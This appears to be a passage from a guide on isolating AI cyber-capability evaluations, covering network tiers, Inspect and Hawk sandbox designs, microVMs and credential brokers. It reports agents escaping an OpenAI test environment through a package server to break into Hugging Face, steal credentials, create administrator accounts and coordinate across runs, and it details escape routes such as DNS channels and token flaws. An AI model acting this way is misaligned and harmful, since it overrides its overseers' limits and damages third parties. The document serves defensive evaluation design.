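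Most of these costs come from rebuilding environments and reviewing exceptions, so the default can cover more tests than the most expensive protections do. Blocking the internet costs very little in a test that never uses it. Hardened isolation takes engineering work, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

That points to three tiers:

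- **Top tier:** any test with an offensive task, reduced safeguards or a model at the developer's highest cyber level. These tests get the strongest isolation, and exceptions are hard to obtain.
- **Middle tier:** every other test in which the model can run code or use online tools. Access still starts switched off, but a low-risk request gets a quick answer.
- **Bottom tier:** tests in which the model only answers questions and has no tools. There is no model-controlled connection to switch off.

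A web-research test would fall into the middle tier. Its designers could ask for live access, but they would have to explain why a stored copy of the web was not enough. A quick answer to their request is important, because the argument about workarounds is much stronger if low-risk requests wait in the same queue as dangerous ones.

### What the example suite needs

The tier determines how strictly testers treat a request for access. To find out whether they need to request access, they can list everything the test uses and check what would stop working without access. For the 40 capture-the-flag tasks, the list is fairly short.

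| Item | Purpose | Real or habitual need? | Narrowest form that meets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model API | Sends the transcript to the model and returns its next step | Real, but only for the harness | One permitted destination, with the key outside the sandbox |
| Software packages | Supply tools for inspecting files and building attacks | The packages are often real needs; downloading them during a run is usually habit | A fixed set, installed before the run |
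| Documentation | Explains tools, file formats and programming languages | Sometimes real; open web search is usually habit | A local copy of selected manuals |
| Target machines | Hold the flag | Real | An internal route to that run's own target and nowhere else |
| Scorer | Checks the submitted answer | Real, but it needs no internet access | A local comparison that the model cannot read or change |

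The list matches Anthropic's default for cyber evaluations, which allows only one outside connection, to the model's own API, and keeps the keys outside the environment.

Evaluators are most likely to mistake habit for need when deciding whether a test requires packages and documentation. Programmers routinely download packages and search the web, so a test computer that can't do either feels broken. UK AISI had a better reason than convenience, because it wanted its agents to have the tools a real attacker would have. But Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. Evaluators can cite a general wish for realism to justify access for every test, including those whose results would be the same without it.

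Web access can also make a result less valid. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), warn that agents can use their tools to cheat. If a model finds a published solution to a capture-the-flag task, its score goes up although it has shown no extra hacking skill. CAISI considers the measurement spoiled if the solution violated the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt never prohibited it. A higher score with the internet on is therefore weak evidence that the task needed the internet.

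The target machine has to work as well as be reachable, and Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. For the example suite, testers could run a known solution to each task inside the closed environment. That takes 40 checks before the 2,000 runs, and each success shows that the task can be solved without the internet. A model might still do worse without reference material, so some requests for documentation may be justified even after a successful check.

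### What makes a need documented

A need is documented when someone has written down which task requires the access, what result the test would lose without it, and which alternatives they have tried. "The suite needs internet access to be realistic" contains none of this. Compare a request for one hypothetical task:

> Task 17 needs a library that isn't in our standard package set. Without it, we lose our only measurement of attacks on this type of file. We tried the two similar libraries in the set, and neither can open the file.

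The second request also shows that the task does not need the internet, because somebody can install the missing library before the run. Writing down a need in this much detail often reveals a way to meet it with less access.

Naming the task that needs internet access limits how many runs get it. Suppose one task in the example suite requires a live connection, and each connected run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider. The chance of at least one harmful run is 18% if testers open the network for the whole suite, but 0.5% if they open it only for that task's 50 runs.

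A reviewer can judge whether the access is worth the risk if the request states which result would be lost without it. If each task counts equally, leaving one out of 40 changes the average success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. So small a change would rarely justify exposing outsiders to risk if the suite's average is all anyone wants to know. The loss is much greater if the task is the only one measuring a particular ability, and a good request includes this information.

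Testers have to describe the offline alternatives they tried in enough detail for someone else to check. "Offline testing was inadequate" could describe a month of work or a guess. A useful record includes what the testers supplied, how many runs they tried and where those runs failed. It should also distinguish blocked requests from failed tasks. If a model tries to download a package in 30 of 50 offline runs but solves the task in 28 of those 30, the attempts reflect habit, and the testers have little reason to open the network.

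## Closing the network

Because only the harness needs an outside connection, a closed design has two zones. The harness runs in a trusted zone that can reach one outside destination, the model API. The sandbox and the target machine are in an untrusted zone, where they can reach only each other.

A single setting can close the network, but then one mistake opens it completely. Anthropic concluded after its July review that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

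### Inspect and Hawk as worked designs

Inspect follows this split, and UK AISI divides isolation into three decisions: which tools the model gets, what protects the host (the machine the sandbox runs on), and what the sandbox can reach over the network. Testers can choose among three plugins. One runs containers with Docker, one runs them across a cluster of machines with Kubernetes, and one runs full virtual machines with Proxmox for high-risk tests.

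Inspect leaves most of these choices to the tester. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, Inspect's built-in "local" option runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation, so it is suitable only if the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox. UK AISI designed the Kubernetes plugin around its own infrastructure and warns that other organisations may have to adapt it.

A tester who assumes that the framework has closed the network may leave it open, as a dispute over the open-weight model Kimi K3 shows. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that an Inspect-based test environment allowed some outbound traffic, including to GitHub, a software-hosting site. The testing company, Frontier Security, called this a sandbox leak and said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. UK AISI replied that users are responsible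 for configuring the tool and that the institute publishes guidance on doing so. UK AISI is right about how Inspect works, but the case is still a good argument for safe default settings.

Hawk, METR's platform, runs Inspect on a Kubernetes cluster and makes more of the choices itself.

| Component on Hawk | Trusted? | What it may reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runner, which contains the harness | Yes | The gateway to the model, and the open internet for installing packages |
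| Sandbox | No | By default, the other machines in the same run and the cluster's name service |
| A separate container for hidden answers, with its network off | The model must not reach it | Nothing; the runner reads and writes its files through the cluster's control interface |
| Outbound proxy, if the tester has named permitted hosts | Yes | Those hosts only |

Hawk has two isolation levels. At the standard level, a task's author can open the network in the task's files. At the strict level, only the configuration for the whole set of tasks can open it, and Hawk will not start a task that requests internet access if that configuration allows none. For the example suite, a reviewer would check one file for network permissions instead of 40. METR's *Isolation Levels* adds that the strict level never silently runs without one of its controls. If the cluster cannot provide the stronger isolation,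 the test fails to start.

Hawk's most sensitive component is the runner. Its outbound access is open, and METR acknowledges that a compromised runner with enough permissions could change the network rules for its own runs. A model that compromised the harness through the output it sends back would therefore gain much more than one that stayed in the sandbox. Installing the packages in advance and limiting the runner to the model gateway would reduce that risk and bring the setup closer to the single outside connection the suite needs.

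### What each layer does

The first layer is the boundary between the sandbox and its host. Code that escapes the sandbox can use the host's network connections, so network restrictions should be enforced somewhere the host cannot change them.

The next step is to block the sandbox's own traffic. Hawk offers a virtual machine with no network card. If the tester has permitted any destinations, a relay carries requests to a proxy outside the machine, which checks them against the list. Even a model with full administrator rights inside the machine cannot add a destination. A proxy is much weaker if the sandbox can also connect directly. In a UK AISI experiment, an agent bypassed the proxy meant to hide the institute's identity from it.

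A second block, at the level of the cluster or the cloud provider's firewall, covers mistakes in the first. Hawk applies a cluster-wide rule to everything in the areas reserved for sandboxes, however a task labels its own machines. The rule blocks access to the cluster's infrastructure and denies other traffic that no rule allows. The same networking software, Cilium, enforces both this rule and the rules for individual tasks, so a flaw in Cilium could weaken both but would not affect a firewall outside the cluster.

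Two blocks are much less likely to fail together if their failures are independent. Suppose each is wrongly left open in 2% of new environments. If the mistakes are unrelated, both blocks are open in 1 environment in 2,500. If a tenth of the mistakes have a common cause, such as a template that generates both sets of rules, both are open in about 1 in 430.

Name resolution, which turns a name such as example.com into a network address, is easy to forget. A sandbox that cannot open a web page may still be able to look up names, and an ordinary name server passes unfamiliar lookups to servers elsewhere on the internet, which can carry information out of the sandbox. Docker routes lookups from its sandboxes through an internal resolver that applies the network policy. Hawk's virtual machines without network cards get placeholder addresses instead of real ones. The example suite could do without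 a name service, because a short file can list the target's name and address.

The last layer separates runs from each other. Hawk's rules prevent one run's machines from connecting to another's, but METR warns that these rules apply to the machine making the connection, and that the shared area of the cluster is not itself a boundary. This separation also protects the measurement, because the 50 attempts at a task are no longer independent if one run can pass its answer to the next.

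| If this layer fails | What the model gains | What should still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox boundary | Control of the host | The cluster or cloud firewall, if the host cannot change it |
| Block on the sandbox's traffic | An attempt at an outside connection | The cluster or cloud firewall |
| Cluster or cloud firewall | Nothing immediately | The block on the sandbox's traffic |
| Name resolution | Outside addresses and a narrow channel for data | Both traffic blocks stop ordinary connections, but lookups may still carry data |
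| Separation between runs | Other runs' machines and perhaps their answers | Both traffic blocks keep the model off the internet, but the scores may be spoiled |

### Containers or virtual machines

A container hides the host's other files, processes and networks from the programs inside it, but those programs still use the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in that kernel can therefore give them control of the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a model that takes over that kernel still does not control the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine designed for running many sandboxes. Google's gVisor is between a container and a virtual machine. It runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program, which handles most of the requests that would otherwise go to the host's kernel.

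| Sandbox type | What a model must usually defeat to control the host | Speed and cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The host's kernel, or a careless setting | Fast, and can use a graphics processor (GPU) |
| gVisor | gVisor, then the host | Extra work on requests to the kernel; no GPUs on Hawk |
| MicroVM | Usually the guest kernel, then the virtual machine software | Fixed memory and processor share; no GPUs on Hawk |

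On 1 July 2026, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj compared these options in a public talk. The Stack reports that he favoured microVMs and said security had to come before performance, though he did not claim escape was impossible. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* also rates microVMs as stronger than gVisor.

The main argument for containers is convenience. METR's figures give it some support, although they compare two versions of one of Hawk's microVMs, not microVMs with containers. On the most restricted version, with half a processor, a loop that started one program after another managed about 35 starts a second. On the least restricted version it managed about 410. At those rates, a software build that starts 100,000 small programs in sequence would take about 48 minutes on the most restricted version and 4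 on the least restricted. The restricted version is slower mainly because it records each program before letting it start. METR also found that the difference disappeared with 64 loops running at once.

Memory may be a bigger constraint than speed. Some of Hawk's microVMs get a fixed 2 GiB each if the task does not specify an amount. With 100 runs at once, each with a sandbox and a target, that comes to 400 GiB, even if most of the machines are idle.

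Stronger isolation can also change the score. By default, Hawk's microVMs do not run 32-bit programs, which some capture-the-flag tasks use. Such a task would fail in all 50 runs, however skilled the model is. METR offers a version that runs these programs, with slightly weaker protection.

The example suite's tasks don't need a GPU, so none of this is a strong reason to run them in plain containers. For a test that does need a GPU, METR requires an explicit setting on strict and suggests compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval of actions or dedicated machines.

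Testers can also put containers inside a virtual machine and get some of the convenience of both. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes this arrangement in SandboxEscapeBench, UK AISI's test of whether models can escape from containers. A model that escapes its container is still inside the virtual machine. The benchmark includes 18 kinds of escape, from simple misconfigurations to kernel flaws.

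### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models reached the internet from an OpenAI evaluation environment that had several of these layers. They were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI's technical report says the runs had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server running Artifactory, a JFrog product.

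OpenAI had added the server partly as a precaution, so that runs could get software packages without contacting a public registry themselves. But the server, which many runs shared, had its own internet connection for fetching packages. It also had flaws that let the models make it send requests for other purposes. Blocking the runs' own traffic did not stop those requests, because they came from a machine that was allowed to connect.

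Agents (models working through a series of steps with tools) first got internet access this way on 26 May, during training. On 4 July their heavy use of the server caused an outage. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, but after the outage it took the server offline, removed a credential that the runs shared, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about and rebuilt the server. The new server came online early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed the next day. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online, agents got back on the internet through flaws OpenAI had not known about.

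On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package server. According to the later technical report, the package server was the main route out, but the sandbox boundary had failed too. This only partly supports early press coverage, including The Stack's, which concluded from OpenAI's first disclosures that the sandbox design was not the problem.

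The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. Dubach (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions and that the agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped to users.

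OpenAI found that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. That intrusion involved a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel, the kind of flaw that makes sharing a kernel risky. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

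Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and published its first account on 21 July.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI immediately denied all outbound access from the affected research environment, required microVMs for everything that ran there and removed the package server. Removing the server was a much stronger measure than the repair in early July, because it protected against undiscovered flaws as well as the ones OpenAI had found and fixed.

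The permanent design requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code and puts two separate layers of network isolation around them, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Additional controls are meant to prevent a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI says the aim is to ensure that compromising a single workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

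High-risk workloads now have no direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that provides cached internet content when a specific workflow needs it. This exception needs careful checking because agents have misused a similar service before. In May, agents in an unrelated workload used OpenAI's web cache to send requests that created content on Hugging Face, then set up a relay there to reach other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. Still, a cache that can fetch live pages or pass on requests could be misused because it connects to outside systems. A fixed copy of selected pages avoids this risk because it has no outside connection.

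### Counting services as well as destinations

An allowlist for the ExploitGym runs could have permitted only the package server and still left the whole internet reachable. InfoQ (2026) reports that the software company GitLab studied the incident and similarly concluded that a list of permitted connections is not the same as a trust boundary.

Every permitted service becomes part of the boundary, so testers need to know what it can reach, whether a run can make it connect there, whether runs can write to it, and who else uses it. OpenAI's package server was a poor choice by all of these measures because it was on the internet, it accepted writes, and many runs shared it.

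Connecting more services raises the risk that a model finds a way out, even if each service looks fairly safe. Suppose each service has a 5% chance of containing a way out that a model will find during a test programme. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that the model will find at least one way out is 23% with five services and 40% with ten.

A single flaw is much more serious when runs can share information. In July, agents left messages for each other on the package server, including working methods and credentials, so later runs did not have to rediscover them. Suppose each of the example suite's 2,000 runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If the runs are separate, an average of 0.2 get out. If they run one after another and every later run copies the first success, the average is about 187. That is an upper limit under these assumptions, because not every model would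 copy the method; some of OpenAI's agents read the messages and declined to take part. A separate, read-only package store for each run would remove this channel.

The model API is also a service, and it can give a model web access even when it is the only destination a suite permits. Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where a sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR advises treating such a tool as a grant of network access and leaving it off in high-risk tests unless the test is about that tool. Hawk's gateway can reject requests that use these tools, but only if the operator has turned this restriction on and the test uses restricted credentials.

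When testers permit a named website, Hawk's proxy usually allows only requests that read from it, which stops most ordinary uploads. Data can still leave in the address of a requested page, and a read request can trigger actions on some sites.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the package server's connection was unnecessary. He suggested that agents ask people or other agents outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. This would work well for the example suite, since its packages are known in advance. It would be slower for tests where the model chooses its tools as it goes, and an outside agent that fetches anything requested could become another indirect route to the internet.

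Keirstead also pointed to hardware data diodes, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. A diode could let packages into a test network without letting anything out. It could not carry all of the sandbox's traffic, because the harness has to send commands in and read results back.

### Can a closed network still fail?

Removing the package server does not make escape impossible. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox and thought the network was closed, but the models got out through flaws that nobody had reported. Virtual machine software and firewalls have unknown flaws too. A good enough model may find one, and the rapid failure of the rebuilt server suggests that testers should not expect a repaired barrier to hold for long.

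This is a good argument against relying only on closing the network, but a weak one for leaving it open. OpenAI's environment blocked direct connections but allowed an indirect one through a connected service, and the failure came through that indirect connection. Without any connected service, the agents would have had to get through the sandbox boundary and then a separate network control. They did get through the sandbox boundary on 9 July, but the outbound block stopped them when they tried to connect directly.

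Closing the network also means a model needs more skill to harm an outsider. In Irregular's environments, where the network was open, guessing a weak password was sometimes enough. At OpenAI, the models first had to find unknown flaws in a commercial product. Far fewer models can do that, though the number is growing, so closing the network helps most in the many tests of models below the frontier.

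Some evidence suggests that well-built sandboxes hold in ordinary use. The automated scan of Anthropic's internal evaluations found misconfigurations but no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though such a scan can miss things. Anthropic still moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and used pre-release models to look for weaknesses in it.

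## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

Blocking network access restricts where a run can connect. Credentials need separate attention because they determine what the run can do over any route that exists, including one nobody knew about. A key is also a short string that a model or a thief can copy, and the copy works until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the run has ended.

A theft from METR illustrates the risk of leaving credentials within a model's reach, although the thief was an outside attacker and not a model under test. METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud machine that held a key to METR's account with a model developer. The machine's web page had a login, but a bug in the AI-written software silently switched it off. An attacker found the page, got the key by asking one of the agents for it, and used it for three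 weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR didn't notice because heavy use looked normal. It often runs large evaluations and was used to seeing strange errors about usage limits. It wasn't paying for the credits, so spending had no natural limit, and at the time METR had no way to set one on such a key. The theft could have been much worse, but this researcher had no access to unreleased models or sensitive data, which METR keeps behind separate barriers.

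### Where keys enter unnoticed

The example suite nominally needs one real key, for the model API, but a harness may also need credentials to download private code, fetch the images (ready-made file systems) that sandboxes start from, and store results. The person who starts the run also has a login token, and the cloud machine has its own permissions. Testers need an inventory of all these credentials so that they don't forget to withhold one.

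| Place | How a key gets there | How to look for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variables, the settings a program inherits when it starts | A developer sets a key for one program, and other programs inherit it | Print the variables from inside a sandbox |
| Images | Someone copies a key into an image while building it; deleting the file later may leave it in an earlier layer | Search every layer of the image |
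| Configuration files | Tools for downloading code or packages save a login | Search home and project folders for known key formats |
| Cloud machine identity | The cloud provider gives temporary credentials to programs that ask | Ask for them from inside a sandbox and confirm that the request fails |
| Logs and transcripts | A program prints its settings, or a log keeps whole requests | Search stored logs for the same key formats |
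| Shared storage | An earlier run leaves a key behind | Search everything a new sandbox can read |

According to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face break-in got a Hugging Face server to disclose its environment variables, which included production credentials. They later collected temporary credentials from the cloud identities of other servers.

A tutorial on the software site Collabnix warns that an agent can log or print a key it finds in an environment variable, or save it to a code repository. The tutorial suggests searching the sandbox's variables for "api_key". This search takes seconds and is worth doing, but it would miss a key with another name, such as HF_TOKEN, which METR uses in one of its examples.

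Logs are an easily overlooked place for credentials to leak because testers create them on purpose. METR's *Security* explains that when Hawk records model traffic in full, it removes known login headers and one standard key field but does not search the rest of the request or the model's reply. If a model finds a password and repeats it, the password is saved in those records.

Searching the environment can miss credentials, because a key may not look like one. Testers should also get a list of valid credentials from every service that issues them and compare it with what the search found. For each credential, they need to know what it gives access to, which runs can read it, when it expires and who can revoke it. If nobody knows what a key is for, it is usually safest to revoke it before the test and see what stops working.

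### Removing the need for a key

Ideally, the run has no credentials. Testers can download packages, datasets and private code in advance, using a login that never enters the test environment. They can also give the sandbox's cloud identity no permissions. In one type of Hawk microVM, a sandbox can still request cloud credentials, but it gets none because its account is not linked to any.

Keeping credentials out of the model's reach mostly takes preparation time. The remaining risk is that a service without a login may still let its users do too much. On 9 July, for example, agents anonymously obtained one-year access tokens from OpenAI's rebuilt package server, then tried and failed to gain administrator rights. A service that anyone can use should offer only files that every run may read, and should not accept writes or issue tokens.

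### A broker outside the sandbox

A run can't do without the model API, so a credential broker should hold that key for it. On Hawk, a model call works like this:

1. The runner, which contains the harness, sends the request to a gateway called Middleman. It identifies itself with a short-lived token, normally that of the person who started the run.
2. Middleman checks whether that person may use the model.
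3. Middleman adds the provider's key and forwards the request to the provider.
4. The runner receives the reply and carries out any command from the model in the sandbox.

Hawk keeps keys out of the sandbox by rejecting any test configuration that contains a model API key, so a tester in a hurry can't paste one in to fix a broken test.

METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes another protection, a separate list that limits which hosts may receive each key. Administrators can change the address to which Middleman sends requests, and the list should keep a mistaken or malicious change from sending the key to an unapproved host. For models on Amazon's Bedrock service, Middleman stores no key. It signs requests with its own cloud identity, which can call only the models on an approved list.

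Users can still bypass Middleman by passing their own provider key to the runner as a secret. This keeps the key out of the sandbox but puts it in the harness, where Middleman's checks don't apply. An organisation running high-risk tests should probably forbid this practice.

Brokers can handle other services too. If a task has to download a private dataset from Hugging Face during the run, Hawk can place a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the token to requests whose host and path match a written rule. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a variation in which the sandbox gets placeholder tokens and the proxy replaces them with real keys, so programs that require a key can run normally.

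The proxy uses computing power and doesn't work with all software. Hawk starts a separate proxy for each run that needs one. The lighter version reserves 0.15 of a processor and 512 MiB of memory, while the heavier one needs a full processor and about 2.75 GiB, including overhead. For 100 simultaneous runs, the lighter version takes 15 processors and 50 GiB, and the heavier one takes 100 processors and 275 GiB. Some programs, including SSH and some Java software, ignore the proxy settings, so they can't reach the service. If a task depends on one of these programs, the model will fail regardless of its ability.

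A model that can't see a token can still do whatever the broker allows. If the token can delete a dataset and the broker's rule permits delete requests, the model can delete the dataset. Collabnix says of a similar tool that even a compromised agent has "nothing to exfiltrate", which is true of the key but doesn't limit what the agent can do through the broker.

The token can also leak. METR warns that some web pages repeat the headers they receive, so the agent would see the token if a rule covered such a page. Nous Research says the proxy's protection also fails if someone steals its private certificate key or hijacks its address. The token behind a broker should therefore still have as few permissions as possible.

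### Dummy credentials for simulated targets

Many capture-the-flag tasks need a credential for the model to find, such as a password in a forgotten file. This should be a dummy credential that testers invent and that works only on the simulated target. A script can generate a new one each time a target starts, so the example suite would use 2,000 different passwords. Each password is useless once the run ends and its target is gone. This also protects the scores, because a model can't solve the task with a password left over from an earlier run.

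The main drawback is the work of building a believable target. A realistic company has accounts with different permissions, and some of its old passwords no longer work. Testers also have to check that the right password opens the target, since the task may otherwise be impossible.

A dummy credential is harmless only if no real system accepts it. Someone who builds a target by copying a live system's settings may forget to replace a password. In the Mythos 5 incident, credentials inside the test environment made internet access possible, so testers shouldn't assume that every credential in a fictional scenario is fake.

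Common passwords are another problem, because a guess that works on the simulated target may also work on a stranger's server. Long random passwords avoid this, but they would defeat the purpose of a task that tests password guessing.

A name clash like the one Anthropic reported adds to the risk because a model with internet access could try the fictional company's passwords on the real company's site. Testers can avoid such clashes by using domain names ending in ".test", which no real company can register, but these names make the simulation easier for the model to detect.

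### Short-lived credentials for a single task

If a broker won't work and a task needs a real credential, testers can issue one that covers only that task and expires soon. For a high-risk test, issuing it would also require an access exception.

Hawk uses such a credential to download private code from GitHub. The runner first uses an identity token from the cluster to prove which job it belongs to. A separate service then creates a read-only GitHub token that covers one repository and expires after an hour. The service records the job, the repository and why it allowed the request. Each request gets its own token, partly because anyone who holds a token can revoke it. If runs shared a token, a model in control of one runner could break the other runs' downloads.

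Someone has to build, secure and maintain the service that issues the tokens. Its master key is especially sensitive because it can create tokens for every private repository the service covers. But going without the service is worse, because Hawk then gives all runners the same Git credential, and METR warns that any runner could copy it.

An expiry time limits the damage from a stolen token but doesn't prevent it, since an hour is more than enough to download most repositories. The identity check may also be weaker than it looks. When a runner requests cloud storage credentials with a missing or incorrect job token, Hawk by default logs the problem but still issues the credentials if the user has sufficient permissions. Operators have to turn on strict enforcement, which is odd for a platform that is otherwise careful about access.

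Narrow permissions limited what one agent could do during the Hugging Face break-in. The agent obtained a production server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to list other resources and read stored secrets. However, a single excessive permission can undo much of the benefit of restricting the rest. Another server's token could read a secret belonging to an access-management tool, which led to administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

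Testers also need to consider whose credential a run uses. Under Hawk's ordinary settings, the runner has the login token of the person who started the run. If that person is an administrator, code in the runner could delete other people's runs or change their scores. METR recommends separate accounts for everyday and administrative work. Hawk also offers restricted credentials that belong to the run, so the runner does not need the person's token.

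The equivalent problem for a whole company is standing access, which means permissions that an account has all the time, even when nobody needs them. Anthropic says a security effort it began in April 2026 reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and retired some shared internal services. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

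Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies. Reducing standing access also protects only the developer's own systems.

### OpenAI's shared credential

Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential to log in to the internal package server. OpenAI had given it to agents because they reasonably needed to download software. A single login was presumably also easier to manage than thousands.

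OpenAI's timeline calls the shared credential a "reader" credential, but it allowed more than downloads. Agents used it to leave messages for each other on the server without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents found a flaw in how the server renewed tokens and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They then created their own administrator accounts.

Sharing the credential made the attack harder to contain. Every workload that had it could have attempted the same attack, and OpenAI couldn't revoke it for one run without cutting off the others. Separate credentials might not have prevented the first attack, because the flaw was in the server and may have been exploitable with any valid login, but they would have let OpenAI shut out one run at a time.

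Sharing also made it harder to tell which workload had made a request, since they all used the same login. Investigators had to rely on other evidence, with some success. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. A separate credential for each run could have let them trace it to the specific run.

OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and removed the shared credential from new research workloads over that day and the next. This was the right change, but it could not fix the server's other flaws, which agents soon used to get out again.

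Earlier agents had also left material from their attacks in storage that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents powered by a different model found this material, which was enough to recover the signing key the server used to mark tokens as genuine. With that key, they could make their own administrator tokens. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but deleting accounts does not stop someone who can make new tokens. After a compromise, testers also have to replace any key that could have been used to create other credentials.

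### One shared key or 2,000 separate keys

Suppose the example suite's 2,000 attempts take four hours each and run 100 at a time, so the suite finishes in 80 hours. The testers could use one model API key valid for 90 days or issue a separate 12-hour key for each attempt. In both cases, the key stays outside the sandbox. If each attempt is allowed up to $50 of model calls, a shared key needs a $100,000 limit.

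| | One shared 90-day key | 2,000 separate 12-hour keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope of one stolen key | Up to $100,000 of model use | Up to $50 of model use |
| Lifetime | 2,160 hours, of which 2,080 are after the suite ends | 12 hours each; the last keys expire 8 hours after the suite ends |
| Attribution | Any of 2,000 runs; the time of use may narrow it to about 100 | One run |
| Effort to revoke | One action, but it interrupts all 100 active runs | One action that interrupts one run; about 300 if nobody knows which key leaked |

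A key's lifetime matters most when there is no spending limit, as with METR's stolen key. The thief used about $28,600 of credits a day. At that rate, a thief would use about $14,300 of credits with a 12-hour key and about $2.6 million with a 90-day key. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials, narrowed some permissions, started monitoring for unusual key use and added spending alerts where it can.

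Separate keys don't make a leak less likely, but they limit what the thief gets and show the testers where to look.

Short-lived keys have some disadvantages. If the service that issues them fails, new runs cannot start. A 12-hour key may also be too short, because the affected runs in Irregular's environments lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If a key expires during a run, the harness can no longer call the model, and the scorer may count this as the model's failure. The harness therefore needs a way to renew its key, so an attacker who controls the harness can renew it too. Tying renewal to an active run at least prevents the attacker from renewing the key after the run ends.

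For 2,000 runs, I think separate keys are clearly worth the effort if a broker can issue them automatically. If staff had to create them by hand, mistakes would be likely, and a shared key that has a low spending limit and expires at the end of the suite might be safer.

### Credentials that strangers have exposed

Testers can withhold or revoke only the credentials they control, but an agent with internet access can find other people's. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other runs could use them. Agents in an unrelated workload had found six such credentials in May. OpenAI also found that models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other evaluations.

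Other developers' models did the same. The internal research model in Anthropic's July disclosure read credentials from a debug page, which shows programmers a website's inner workings and should not have been public. Gemini broke in twice using credentials from a public repository, as Willison (2026) also highlights.

A model can open an account itself, so it may not need to find a credential. Mythos 5 signed up for an email address and then used it to register with PyPI. In UK AISI's incident, an agent left accounts on GitHub with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used the accounts. The institute had not issued these accounts, so a list of its credentials could not have included them.

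Only a closed network stops a run from finding or using other people's credentials online. Minimising credentials still matters if that isolation fails, since a tester's own keys may open systems that a stranger's password would not. But a test with internet access should not count as a test without credentials, even if the testers supply none. If testers find someone else's working password in a transcript, they can't revoke it, so they should tell the owner or the service that issued it.

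## Offline substitutes for the internet and what they fail to measure

A closed network also cuts a model off from things it may reasonably need, such as software, manuals and websites. Testers can put copies of most of these inside the test environment. No copy is complete, so an offline test can make a model look weaker than it is, or occasionally stronger.

### Software: built-in packages and frozen mirrors

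The simplest substitute is to install the software before the test. Testers build the sandbox's image on a connected machine, add the tools, and start every run from a saved copy. All 2,000 runs of the example suite then use the same software versions.

The tools installed for a task can reveal how to solve it. If the task's image contains a single unusual decryption program, for example, the model has a strong hint about what to do. Giving all 40 tasks the same large tool set avoids this. Because images can share layers, a 5 GB tool set takes up 5 GB in total, rather than the 200 GB needed for 40 separate copies.

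Even a large set of preinstalled tools makes the model's choice easier than it would be in real life. An attacker has to find a useful package among the hundreds of thousands in a public registry, while the model only has to look through what is installed. But if the tool the model would have chosen isn't installed, the test is harder than real life.

A frozen package mirror gives the model more choice. It is a copy of part of a public registry, kept on a server inside the test network with no outside connection. Testers build it by listing the packages that known solutions use, then adding popular packages and common attack tools. A program collects everything those packages depend on and records a checksum, a short fingerprint of each file's contents, so that later changes are easy to spot. The model can use ordinary installation commands, but if it requests a package that the mirror lacks,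 the request fails and the server logs it. Unlike the mirror, the package server that OpenAI provided before July 2026 had its own route to the internet.

Testers can use the log of failed requests to decide what to add. If a model keeps asking for the same missing package and mostly fails the task, they can add the package and repeat those runs. They also need to repeat the runs for any other model in the comparison, because otherwise the newer model gets a better tool set.

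Images and mirrors immediately start going out of date. This matters most for tools that exploit recently discovered flaws, since many real systems don't have the fix yet. Updating the tools solves that problem but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Testers can rerun one older model with both the old and new tools to find out how much of a change in scores comes from the tools.

### Information: a stored copy of the web

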